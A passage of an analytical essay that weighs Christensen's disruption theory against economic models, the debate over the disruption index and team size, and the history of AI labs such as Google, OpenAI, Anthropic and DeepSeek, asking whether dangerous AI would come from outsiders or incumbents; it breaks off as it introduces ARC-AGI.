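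King and Tucci compared incumbents with one another, so their finding does not show that incumbents were as fast as entrants. They also recorded which drive sizes a firm made, but not who bought them. In their data, Seagate entered the 3.5-inch market in 1988, although it had failed to win the laptop makers as customers. The finding still poses a problem for Christensen's mechanism. If powerful customers control the budget, their influence should be strongest in the firms that sell them the most.

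### Old profits and new rivals

In 1962, decades before Christensen, Kenneth Arrow described a reason for incumbents to be slow that does not depend on any fault in how they choose projects. Suppose a monopolist's old product earns 100 a year and a new one would earn 140. The monopolist gains only 40 from introducing it, because the new profit replaces the old. An entrant that took over the whole market with the same product would gain 140. If development costs the equivalent of 60 a year, the entrant will go ahead and the monopolist won't. Economists call this the replacement effect, and they call the loss of a firm's old sales to its own new product cannibalisation.

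Arrow's monopolist is sure to keep the 100 if it does nothing. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) considered a monopolist whose rival is about to enter. Suppose entry would leave the incumbent with 30 and earn the rival 50. If the incumbent gets the innovation first and keeps the rival out, it has 140 instead of 30. Getting it first is therefore worth 110 to the incumbent, while entering is worth only 50 to the rival. The incumbent will outspend the rival whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined (here 140 against 80), which is normally the case because competition lowers prices.

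In practice, a firm rarely knows whether a rival will enter the market. Jennifer Reinganum (1983) analysed a race in which the date of success is uncertain, and found that an incumbent will invest less than a challenger if the new product would completely replace the old one. A much simplified version with the same numbers shows why. In this version, p is the chance that a rival will bring out the product if the incumbent does not.

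- If the new product destroys the old one, the incumbent gains 40 when no rival was coming and 140 when one was, or 40 + 100p on average. The entrant's gain is 140, so the incumbent always has less reason to invest unless the rival is certain to succeed.
- If the old product survives in competition with the new one, the incumbent gains 40 + 70p on average and the entrant gains 50. The incumbent has more reason to invest once p is above one in seven.

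Much therefore depends on how seriously managers take the threat, and on this point the economics and Christensen's account can support each other. An incumbent that never looks at the market where a small product is selling will estimate that p is close to zero, and given that estimate, it is rational to wait. Clark Gilbert's study of newspapers facing digital media, which Christensen and colleagues discuss, similarly found that executives put more resources into the new medium when they saw it as a threat than when they saw it as an opportunity, though other habits still made it harder to use the medium well. Debruyne and Reibstein (2005), in *Competitor See, Competitor Do*, found that incumbents are more likely to enter a new market when similar companies do.

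Josh Lerner (1997) looked for such a race among disk drive makers between 1971 and 1988. Firms that trailed the leader in storage density were the most likely to improve their drives, which fits models in which the leader has the most to lose from change. Existing customers valued density, so Lerner's result concerns sustaining innovation, where Christensen found established firms ahead. The two findings are compatible because an established firm can trail the leader in density.

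### How much of the delay was cannibalisation

Theory alone cannot settle which motive is stronger. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured their strength among disk drive makers between 1981 and 1998, focusing on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami typed up 1,378 yearly firm records from the same annual reports that Christensen had used. Across five generations of drives, only about half the incumbents ever made the next size, and those that did were roughly two years behind the entrants.

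Igami first used prices and quantities to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, which determines how much a new drive would cannibalise an old one. Igami next estimated production costs and used them to calculate a firm's profit with any given number of competitors, and so how much it would gain by keeping a rival out. Igami then modelled each firm as choosing every year whether to stay as it was, leave, or bring out the new drive, and estimated the development costs, separately for incumbents and entrants, that best explained firms' actual choices. Finally, Igami simulated the industry's history with firms that ignored one motive at a time.

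Cannibalisation explained at least 57 per cent of the gap between incumbents and entrants (at least 51 per cent in Igami's drafts of 2011 and 2013). Incumbents were slow even though they had a strong motive to pre-empt rivals and could develop the new drive at substantially lower cost than entrants.

The cost estimate is the strongest evidence against Christensen's mechanism. Igami inferred costs from firms' behaviour, so if internal procedures had led incumbents to turn down profitable drives, their estimated development costs should have been unusually high. The estimates were low instead. Igami suggests that much of what earlier researchers took for organisational inertia may have been cannibalisation.

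But the model assumes that firms correctly anticipate how the market will develop, which Christensen would not accept. Seagate's executives did not when they cancelled the 3.5-inch drive because of a low sales forecast. Igami also treats the two sizes as competing for the same desktop computers, which was true by the late 1980s but much less so in 1985. The model therefore cannot account for a mistaken forecast about a separate market, and some of the delay caused by such a mistake may have been counted as cannibalisation. The 57 per cent is good evidence that old profits mattered a great deal, but weaker evidence about why any particular firm was late.

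### What firms keep and what their employees take

Some incumbents survive even when a newcomer has the better technology. Mary Tripsas (1997) studied the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, through several changes that made their engineering skills obsolete. The old firms' first attempts at a new kind of machine were often inferior to the entrants', but printers kept buying from the old firms because they owned the typefaces that printers wanted and had the staff to sell and service the machines. Economists call these complementary assets, meaning things other than the technology that a firm needs to profit from it.

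Such assets can also make it sensible to leave the innovation to someone else. Disney had theme parks, marketing and distribution when computer animation arrived. King and Baatartogtokh describe how it worked with Pixar and later bought the company. A post office's vans and sorting halls, however, were no help in running an email service.

Employees who leave an incumbent can take its knowledge with them, but not its typefaces or sales force. Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues (2004) studied spin-outs in the disk drive industry and found that those whose parent companies were more capable when the employees left knew more and were more likely to survive. Parents that were strong both in technology and in reaching new markets early produced fewer spin-outs than parents strong in only one. A plausible reason is that people leave when their employer knows how to build something but does nothing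 with it, as Seagate did with the 3.5-inch drive.

Factors besides knowledge helped new firms. According to a summary by Christensen and colleagues, a 1998 study by Christensen and two co-authors found that entrants were less likely to fail if they were relatively large, adopted the design that was becoming standard, arrived at the right time and aimed at a new group of customers. The law also matters, because a contract that forbids employees to compete with their former employer can prevent a spin-out.

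In Igami's results, the firms that could develop the new drive most cheaply were slow to do it. Spin-outs make sense of this odd combination, because a spin-out takes some of the incumbent's know-how but not its profits from the old product. In Arrow's example, a spin-out would have much of the incumbent's skill and would stand to gain the full 140, as an entrant would.

### When an incumbent should move first

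Christensen's theory predicts that an incumbent will move first when its main customers want the product, however difficult or expensive it is to develop. Under Arrow's replacement effect, an incumbent moves first when the product would add to its profits instead of replacing them. These predictions often agree, so the best tests are cases where they differ. IBM led the way on thin-film heads even though they made its older drives obsolete. Christensen's theory predicts this and the replacement effect alone does not, though IBM might have been trying to pre-empt other established firms that were after the same advance. Seagate's decision not to make a 3.5-inch drive for laptops in 1985 is better evidence for Christensen than the IBM case, because the drive would have cost little to develop and taken few of Seagate's existing sales, so by Arrow's reasoning the company should have gone ahead.

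An incumbent will move first to pre-empt a rival only if its managers believe that the rival is close and that moving early will keep it out or at least discourage it. They are most likely to believe this about a product aimed openly at their own customers. Complementary assets, such as the incumbent's typefaces or service staff, raise the return on a new product if its buyers still need them, but they also let the incumbent enter second and survive.

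If newcomers are often first simply because there are more of them, the cost of entry matters most. When a new product is cheap to develop, many newcomers will try, and one of them will probably be first even if the incumbents try just as hard. Few will try when development costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as it did for thin-film heads.

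## Whether small research teams produce more disruptive science

Christensen's evidence is about companies competing for customers. Researchers who study science have asked separately whether small teams produce more original work than large ones, regardless of who employs them. They measure team size by counting a paper's authors, a patent's inventors or a software project's main contributors. Unlike Christensen, they call a work "disruptive" if later researchers cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that the new work has displaced the old.

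Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) reported in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* that small teams' work was more disruptive in this sense, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. They mention Christensen only in passing, for the idea that small groups with little to lose will try untested things. Critics began to dispute their finding within a few years, and in October 2026 two researchers argued the opposite.

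### How the disruption index works

Wu and colleagues used the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith had introduced in 2017 to study patents. To score a paper, one collects every later paper that cites either it or something in its reference list, and sorts them into three groups:

- N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
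- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

and runs from −1 to 1. If the counts are 30, 50 and 20, D is (30 − 50)/100, or −0.2. Most of the people who used this paper also went back to its sources, so it counts as developmental, meaning that it added to earlier work without replacing it. N_R cannot change the sign, but it can shrink the score. With 920 papers in that group instead of 20, D would be −20/1,000, or −0.02.

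Wu and colleagues illustrate the scale with two physics papers that have about the same number of citations. A 1987 paper on self-organised criticality, a theory of how systems such as sandpiles naturally move towards the point of collapse, scores 0.86 because most later researchers cited it without the earlier work it built on. A 1995 paper on making a Bose–Einstein condensate from sodium atoms scores −0.58 because researchers nearly always cited it together with Bose, Einstein and other predecessors. Developmental papers can still be great ones, as the 1995 paper contributed to a Nobel Prize.

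As a check, Wu and colleagues showed these two examples to 20 scientists and asked them to name disruptive and developmental papers in their own fields. The papers the scientists called disruptive scored higher than the developmental ones in about 83 per cent of pairings.

### What Wu, Wang and Evans found

They started with more than 65 million works: 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, 5 million American patents, and 16 million software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and copy code. Many of these works had no citations to analyse. The results on team size come from 24 million articles, 2.5 million patents and only 26,900 software projects.

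As teams grew from one member to fifty, the average disruption score fell by 70 percentiles for articles, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Among single-author papers, 8.6 per cent were in the most disruptive 5 per cent of all papers, compared with 1.4 per cent of ten-author papers. But ten-author papers were 50 per cent more likely to be among the most cited.

Percentiles make the effect look larger than it is on the index itself. Most papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in D moves a paper past many others. In the same data, review articles average −0.0009, which is the 46th percentile, and the research articles they review average 0.0008, which is the 77th. A difference of 0.0017 on a scale two units long thus spans 31 percentiles. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) gave the effect in raw units in an earlier draft, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted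 It*, where each additional team member lowered D by 0.00027.

Different sorts of people may also work in teams of different sizes. A theorist who writes alone might produce more disruptive papers than a member of a huge experiment for reasons unrelated to team size. In the draft, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person for 88,863 scholars. The effect fell to 0.00018 per member, about two-thirds of the original. When they also controlled for topic, judged from the wording of titles and abstracts, it was 0.00017. The 2019 paper repeated the comparison for 38 million authors and again found lower scores in larger teams. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't only a difference between people. But scientists choose which projects to do alone, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their topic controls might miss differences between one person's projects.

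The result for patents is more fragile. Applicants and patent examiners both add citations to a patent, and Wu and colleagues used only the applicants' because they argue that examiners cite competing inventions rather than those the inventor built on. That seems reasonable, but their draft shows that with examiners' citations, larger teams' patents score as more disruptive.

Engineering and computer science were the only fields in which the pattern consistently failed. Wu and colleagues point out that their database covers journals, while researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences. They may be right that this explains the exception, but it also leaves the claim largely untested in computer science, which includes most AI research.

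Wu and colleagues also found that small teams drew more on old and unpopular work in their citations, and large teams on recent successes. They suggest that large teams need a steady flow of money and results to "pay the bills", and so can't risk failing. This explanation resembles Christensen's account of resource allocation, but they have only indirect evidence for it. Small teams with grants from major government agencies were just as developmental as large teams with such grants. Perhaps the agencies choose safe projects, or applicants propose projects they expect the agencies to like.

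### Long reference lists and low scores

Critics noticed well before 2026 that a longer reference list can distort the index. Every extra reference gives later researchers another chance to cite both a paper and one of its sources. Suppose the paper in the worked example had a longer list, and ten of the 30 papers that cited it but none of its original references also cited one of the added works. Those ten would move from N_F to N_B, and D would fall from −0.2 to (20 − 60)/100, or −0.4, although the paper's content was the same. A longer list also brings in more papers that cite only the references, which raises N_R and pushes D towards zero. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) describes several variants that try to reduce such distortions, including one that disregards later papers that cite fewer than five of the references.

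If larger teams write longer reference lists, some of the small-team advantage could come from this arithmetic. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, tested the effect of reference-list length using the journal *PNAS*, which began publishing some articles in a longer online format in 2011. The long articles had 39 per cent more references but similar numbers of authors and citations, and their D scores were closer to zero. The number of references accounted for the whole difference in scores. They then analysed 7.8 million papers from many journals, allowing for the number of references and citations, and found that D rose slightly with team size. The increase between two authors and 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they regarded as noise.

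Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted only five years of citations, and that small teams' papers take longer to find readers. (Lingfei Wu co-wrote both the 2019 study and this reply.) Using the same statistical model, they too found a positive slope after five years, but it became negative for papers with a decade or more of citations.

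Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, reopened the dispute with an analysis of 47 million papers, each with at least five references. They reproduced the small-team advantage on the standard index. But they found that the average score drops steeply as reference lists lengthen, turns negative at about 11 references and reaches its lowest point at around 30. To find out how much of this decline came from the arithmetic of the index, they shuffled the citation links at random while keeping each paper's number of references and citations almost unchanged. No paper in a shuffled network has really displaced another, yet about 85 per cent of the decline remained. This is their strongest result, because differences in scientific content cannot explain it.

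Huang and Xie next tried to make the reference lists comparable. They randomly deleted references from papers with more than one author until list lengths had the same distribution at every team size as they did for single-author papers. They then recalculated the index, and larger teams scored higher with citations counted over two years, over thirty years and without limit. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a positive slope appears only when the citation period is too short.

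The deletion test is less convincing than the shuffling. Deleting a reference tends to raise a paper's score, because a later paper that cited both the paper and the reference now seems to cite only the paper. Huang and Xie deleted references only from papers with more than one author. They describe the exercise as a diagnostic and do not claim a causal effect.

Their own averages also complicate the explanation. In the 2010s, papers by ten or more authors cited an average of 43 works, and single-author papers cited 36. In the 1980s, single-author papers had the longer lists, averaging 25 works to the larger teams' 22. The main deletion test used papers from before 1990, and average list length can't explain why single authors scored higher in that period. But many single-author papers have very short lists, where the index is highest, and this may matter more than the average.

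### A new measure and the objection to it

Huang and Xie also proposed a replacement, the one-reference disruption index. It compares a paper with one of its references at a time, as if the paper had cited nothing else, and averages the results, so a long reference list no longer lowers a paper's score. On this measure, the average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The increase appears in all four broad fields of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

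They tested whether the new index could pick out celebrated papers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen celebrated paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Chance would give 50%.

| Celebrated papers | Standard index | One-reference index |
|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 79 | 94 |
| Nobel Prize | 73 | 98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 60 | 98 |
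| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 55 | 94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 40 | 98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 26 | 95 |

The standard index ranks the *Science* breakthroughs below ordinary papers about three times out of four. Either the index is a poor measure of disruption, or most breakthroughs are not disruptive in this sense.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, defend the second possibility. Their main example is the sodium condensate paper. In 1995 physicists made the first Bose–Einstein condensate from a dilute gas, using rubidium atoms. Another group soon made one from sodium that was more than a hundred times larger. The sodium experiment extended the rubidium one rather than replacing it, which fits the paper's score of −0.55 on the standard index. (The score was −0.58 in the 2019 study, which used a different database.)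 On the one-reference index, the paper scores +0.61.

The difference arises because a simple average gives little-known references as much weight as famous ones. The sodium paper scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper, which has more than 5,000 citations, and −0.04 against a paper on a similar lithium experiment, which has more than 2,000. It scores +0.89 and +0.96 against two earlier papers on methods of trapping atoms, which have about 350 and 150 citations.

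Lin and colleagues show algebraically that this will happen often. Suppose that N later papers cite the paper under study, that a of them also cite a particular reference, and that b papers cite the reference alone. The score for that reference is

(N − 2a) / (N + b)

which is negative only if a is more than half of N. Take a paper with 1,000 citations and a reference with 100. Even if all 100 papers that cite the reference also cite the paper, the score is (1,000 − 200)/1,000, or 0.8. A reference with so few citations cannot produce a low score, however heavily the paper relied on it. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, so the average tends towards 1 as the list grows.

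Lin and colleagues studied 9.4 million journal articles and found that, among papers with the same number of authors, those with longer reference lists scored higher on the one-reference index. Huang and Xie had also seen a rise, but thought it might reflect real differences in how papers with long lists relate to earlier work. If Lin and colleagues are right, the new measure replaces a penalty for long lists with a bonus, which would raise larger teams' scores wherever they cite more.

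The new measure also has trouble distinguishing disruptive major discoveries from developmental ones. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 have negative scores on the standard index, and 106 of those have positive scores on the new one. Lin and colleagues also tried ignoring the minus sign on the standard index, so that −0.55 counted as 0.55. In their sample, this raised the standard index's success rate at identifying Nobel papers from 78 to 89 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the new measure. Counting developmental and disruptive papers equally therefore removes more than half of the new measure's advantage in this test.

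Papers with many citations will also tend to score highly, because the formula's lowest possible score for any given reference rises with N. Prize-winning papers have many citations, and larger teams' papers have somewhat more than average. The one-reference index may therefore partly measure fame, which would help explain both its success with prizes and its result on team size.

### What remains in dispute

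Lin and colleagues' best evidence for the original finding compares papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. At each reference count, papers with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be in the most developmental 5 per cent, especially when they had ten or more authors. This comparison is cleaner than deleting references because it leaves the papers unchanged. But Lin and colleagues do not report the same comparison for the most disruptive papers, and large teams could produce more of those as well.

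The two sides even disagree about whether the standard index falls as reference lists lengthen. Lin and colleagues see no consistent trend, while Huang and Xie measured a fall of about 0.0165. They may disagree partly because this fall is small on an index that runs from −1 to 1. But it is still about sixty times the change per additional author in Wu and colleagues' draft, which makes it large enough to distort a comparison between team sizes.

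The answer depends largely on which predecessors a measure of disruption should count. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, concluded that the standard index measures a paper's ability to displace its most-cited reference. The sodium paper, for example, scores −0.55 overall and −0.59 against the rubidium paper. Huang and Xie's main results weight every reference equally, although they also define a version that weights references by their citations. For the four references of the sodium paper described above, the average is about +0.3 with equal weights and about −0.3 with citation weights. Neither result on team size is secure when the choice of weights can reverse the sign for a single well-understood paper.

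Without using an index, Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same field and decade. Large teams clearly do important work, but a few very large teams can raise an average considerably, and important work does not necessarily displace earlier work. In *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, Lin and Wu (2023) also avoided relying on citations, by looking for the first paper to use a new scientific concept in its title. Smaller teams were more likely to introduce a concept, with pairs ahead of single authors, but the correlation with team size across 88 million papers was only −0.002.

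Repeating the original analysis on more data doesn't resolve the dispute. *SciSciNet* (2023), a public database for research on science, shows the same small-team pattern across 48.6 million publications, but it uses the standard index, so the result is just as sensitive to reference lists.

Comparisons based on disruption scores also leave out uncited papers. In Huang and Xie's data, 39 per cent of single-author papers were never cited, compared with 14.5 per cent of papers by ten or more authors. As a rough guide, applying those rates to the 2019 figures reduces the share of highly disruptive papers from 8.6 to about 5.2 per cent for single authors and from 1.4 to 1.2 per cent for teams of ten, which leaves single authors ahead by a smaller margin.

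Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, who have studied the disruption index for years, write in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* (2026) that it is unclear whether the index measures what it is supposed to. They find no agreement on a better variant. They plan to ask about 18,000 immunologists to name revolutionary papers in their field, and then check whether those papers have high scores. They expect about 500 replies. The survey will cover only one field, but it will test the index against the judgement of people who know the work.

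### Small teams inside large companies

Both sides in this dispute measure team size by counting the names on a piece of work. By this measure, three inventors at IBM count as a small team, and a start-up whose twelve employees all sign a paper counts as a large one. Several small organisations can also form a large team by writing a paper together. Huang and Xie's result is therefore not evidence in favour of large firms.

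Wu and colleagues looked separately at the five companies with the most American patents and found that larger teams did less disruptive work there too. If small teams do have more disruptive ideas, a large company can employ many such teams, as Google did with the one that developed the transformer. But the company can still lose a market to a new firm if it shelves their work, as Seagate did with the 3.5-inch drive.

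## Where breakthroughs in AI have come from

IBM led on thin-film heads, which its customers wanted, but Seagate cancelled a small drive for which its customers had no use. According to premise 3, the step from present AI to dangerous AI would be like the small drive, in that a large lab would turn it down and an outsider would pick it up. Past advances in AI are the best evidence on whether this is right. For each one, it helps to know who had the idea, who paid to develop it, and whether either was an outsider.

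### Sustaining or disruptive

The Christensen Institute, a think tank that Christensen co-founded, holds that whether AI is disruptive or sustaining depends on the business that uses it. Its test for a disruptive business follows Christensen's definition and also requires that the product can improve without taking on the incumbents' costs and that incumbents have good reason to ignore it.

A new frontier model fails this test on every point. Its first buyers are mostly programmers and businesses that already pay for the previous model. They want a model that makes fewer mistakes and handles longer tasks, and the new one improves on both. It costs a great deal to train, and rival labs study it within hours of its release. Christensen's theory, read strictly, therefore predicts that established labs will lead on capability, as IBM did with thin-film heads.

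Small models that people run on their own machines do much better on it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, is a good example. University researchers in Munich devised the method behind it, and Stability AI, a start-up, provided the computing, worth about $600,000 at market rates. Stratechery's *AI and the Big Five* recounts that the model could run on some home graphics cards from the start and on an iPhone within weeks. Stratechery's author, Ben Thompson, thought its pictures were worse than those of the big online services but expected it to take some of their customers. Outsiders invented and paid for Stable Diffusion, but it did not go on to lead the field. By mid-2025, Thompson's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* put Google clearly ahead in generating images and video.

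Much of the confusion about whether AI is disruptive comes from not saying whom it disrupts. Ojomo (2025), in *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*, compares ChatGPT and Gemini to the transistor radio, because organisations first adopt them for minor tasks and will later use them for central ones. That may be right, but the incumbents in this comparison are the firms and professions that do the work now, so it doesn't help predict which lab will build the best model. The answer also varies among technology companies. In 2025, Thompson rated AI as sustaining for Apple, Meta, and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, but disruptive for Google, because a chatbot's answer leaves less room for search advertising.

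Donnelly's *How disruptive is AI really going to be?* repeats a simpler rule from Thompson, that an innovation must be sustaining if incumbents can respond to it. By this rule AI is sustaining, since every large technology company has responded. But the rule can be applied only in hindsight, and it doesn't account for late responses like Seagate's, which came three years late.

### The case for disruption from below

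Mukunda (2026), a friend and protégé of Christensen's, argued in Bloomberg that the frontier labs are extremely vulnerable to disruption because only the most demanding customers can support their costs. OpenAI spent $6 billion on share-based pay in 2025, nearly half its revenue, and has pledged $1.4 trillion for data centres. A company that sells last year's level of capability has no such costs. The price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, charged about 90 per cent less than OpenAI for comparable models. Once most customers have as much intelligence as they need, they will buy a cheaper model.

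Mukunda's evidence that customers have reached this point is thin. When OpenAI retired an older model, GPT-4o, some users protested because they preferred its warmth to the greater ability of its successor. But only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million users were still choosing it each day, and a preference for warmth hardly shows that other users had enough intelligence. Mukunda's own use of AI suggests the opposite. Mukunda now gives Claude, Anthropic's model, tasks that would have been unthinkable a year earlier and that take ten times as many tokens.

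Later figures also suggest that buyers want more. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Cheap models improved a great deal too. In mid-2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful and inexpensive open-weight model, which Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* called the first major crack in the investors' story. The Anthropic figures measure revenue, not profit, so Mukunda could still be right about who makes money in the end. But small disk drives caught up because their capacity grew faster than buyers' needs. If buyers' needs for AI grow as fast as cheap models improve, those models will continue to fall short.

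Even if Mukunda is right, the companies that win in this account sell a capability that a frontier lab reached first, which is why they can sell it cheaply. They would take the market without ever leading in capability. That could still be dangerous, but it is not the breakthrough by an outsider that premise 3 describes.

Mukunda also exempts artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the argument, writing that Christensen's theory covers continuous, incremental innovation, while AGI would be a discontinuous leap to which other economic rules apply. The exemption is doubtful because Christensen counted some radical innovations as sustaining. But anyone who accepts it cannot also use the theory to predict who will build AGI.

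### The transformer and Google's delay

Before 2017, translation programs mostly used recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. This is slow because graphics chips are fast only when they do many calculations at once. Many of these programs also used a mechanism called attention, which let the network look back at particular words. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced a network that used attention without recurrence.

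For each word, their network, the transformer, computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key to score how relevant each word is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. In "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", the network can learn to give "animal" a large weight when it processes "it". If "wide" replaces "tired", the weight should move to "street". The formula processes all the words at once, so a longer sentence does not need more sequential steps.

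In English-to-German translation, the larger version of the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. That was 2 points better than any earlier system, and training took about an eighth of the compute used for Google's previous best. Users of Google Translate already wanted better translations, so the transformer began as a sustaining innovation. It was also an architectural one, because attention and most of the other components already existed. The team was small, but Google employed nearly all of its eight researchers and paid for the work.

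Google invented the transformer but was slow to sell products based on it. It added the technology to existing products, and from October 2019 it used a transformer called BERT to interpret search queries. In January 2020 its researchers described a chatbot called Meena, but the company did not release it. Google first released a chatbot to the public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

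Former employees blamed the company's size in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished. Ideas needed approval from several layers of management, and one of the transformer's inventors, Illia Polosukhin, said that Google would not move for anything less than a billion-dollar business. The column put Google's AI workforce at 7,133 people, against about 150 AI researchers at OpenAI. (The comparison is rough, since the first figure comes from LinkedIn profiles and covers everyone working on AI.)

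Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, has suggested that Google suffered from an "innovator's curse". Besiroglu compares Google to RCA, whose engineers built a portable transistor radio in the 1950s. RCA saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior, and Sony used such radios to enter the American market, relying for years on technology licensed from RCA. Besiroglu argues that Google, Meta and Microsoft similarly did much of the research on AI, but newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere led in turning language models into products. Christensen usually recommends a separate organisation for the new business, but Besiroglu notes that Google's AI labs already had considerable independence, and that this does not seem to have been enough.

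Besiroglu offers this as speculation, and the facts fit at least three explanations. Managers may have turned down chatbots because no existing customer wanted them, as Christensen would expect. They may have seen that a good chatbot would reduce search advertising revenue, which is the replacement effect. Or Google may have worried that a chatbot's false statements would damage its reputation. Any of these would have caused a delay, so we can't tell from the delay alone which was responsible.

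Besiroglu's argument is also about who led in products. Google's researchers were never far from the frontier, and after ChatGPT alarmed the company, it released a rival within months. Its Gemini models are now among the strongest. Seagate likewise had a working prototype when it cancelled the 3.5-inch drive. Neither case shows that a large organisation is unable to build a new technology, and the ability to build it is what matters if the technology is dangerous.

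### How OpenAI and Anthropic became incumbents

OpenAI was an outsider with unusually wealthy backers. When it began as a non-profit in December 2015, Fortune (2015) listed Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud division among them. The backers had promised $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google.

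OpenAI's early language models are the best example in AI of the pattern that premise 3 requires. OpenAI trained the first GPT in 2018 on eight graphics chips in about a month. Its successor, GPT-2, could attempt almost any written task without special training, but it translated far worse than programs built for translation. It was a poor product by the measures existing customers cared about, so a company that ran a translation service had little reason to put its best engineers on it.

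The pattern does not hold at the next stage. Makers of small disk drives could improve them cheaply with bought-in parts, but OpenAI improved its models mainly by making them larger, and GPT-3 took several thousand times as much compute as the first GPT. The idea for the transformer came from Google, OpenAI decided to scale it up, and money from Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world, made that possible. When ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI could offer it free partly because, as Stratechery points out, Microsoft was supplying computing on very favourable terms.

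Anthropic's history is similar, except that its founders came from OpenAI, which was already a frontier AI lab. They left after disagreeing with OpenAI over safety, including how quickly to release powerful models. Amazon and Google became major investors in Anthropic.

Both companies are now incumbents. OpenAI was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic went public the same month and raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic had also made nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, according to The Straits Times. An entrant hoping to repeat OpenAI's rise would face rivals with several hundred times the sum that OpenAI's backers promised in 2015.

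Money does not guarantee success either, because a lab needs people who know how to use compute as well as the compute itself. The investor Gavin Baker once said at an event held by The Information that new start-ups might be too late to catch Google and Musk's xAI, which had established models, many users and supercomputers. His warning about start-ups has held up better than his choice of xAI as an example. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how xAI built two gigantic data centres in record time, failed to become an important lab, and is now handing one of the centres to Anthropic because it cannot use it.

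### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

DeepSeek is the most famous case of an outsider that seemed to need very little money. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for it. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight general-purpose language model, and in January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight version trained to reason at length before answering.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

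Many people took the first figure for the cost of building a frontier lab, although DeepSeek had stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the hardware. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3 would cost more than $60 million at, say, $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that all of DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That estimate is uncertain, but even a much lower sum would be far more than a few people with a good idea could afford.

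DeepSeek's engineers advanced the field by training V3 very efficiently and by showing publicly that a model could learn to reason largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. But OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months before DeepSeek released R1. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 79.2 per cent. DeepSeek matched a capability that an established lab had already demonstrated, and offered it at a much lower price.

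DeepSeek looks like a low-end disruption, and investors treated it as one. Axios' venture capital writer suggested at the time that it could be an "extinction-level event" for funds that had bet everything on frontier labs. The same writer admitted in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had since released much more powerful models and greatly increased their revenues. DeepSeek is evidence that independent groups can follow the leading labs quickly, but not that they make breakthroughs first.

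### Very small reasoning models

Two much smaller projects in 2025 came closer to Christensen's description. Both concerned ARC-AGI, a series of tests made up of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Large language models did surprisingly poorly on these puzzles.

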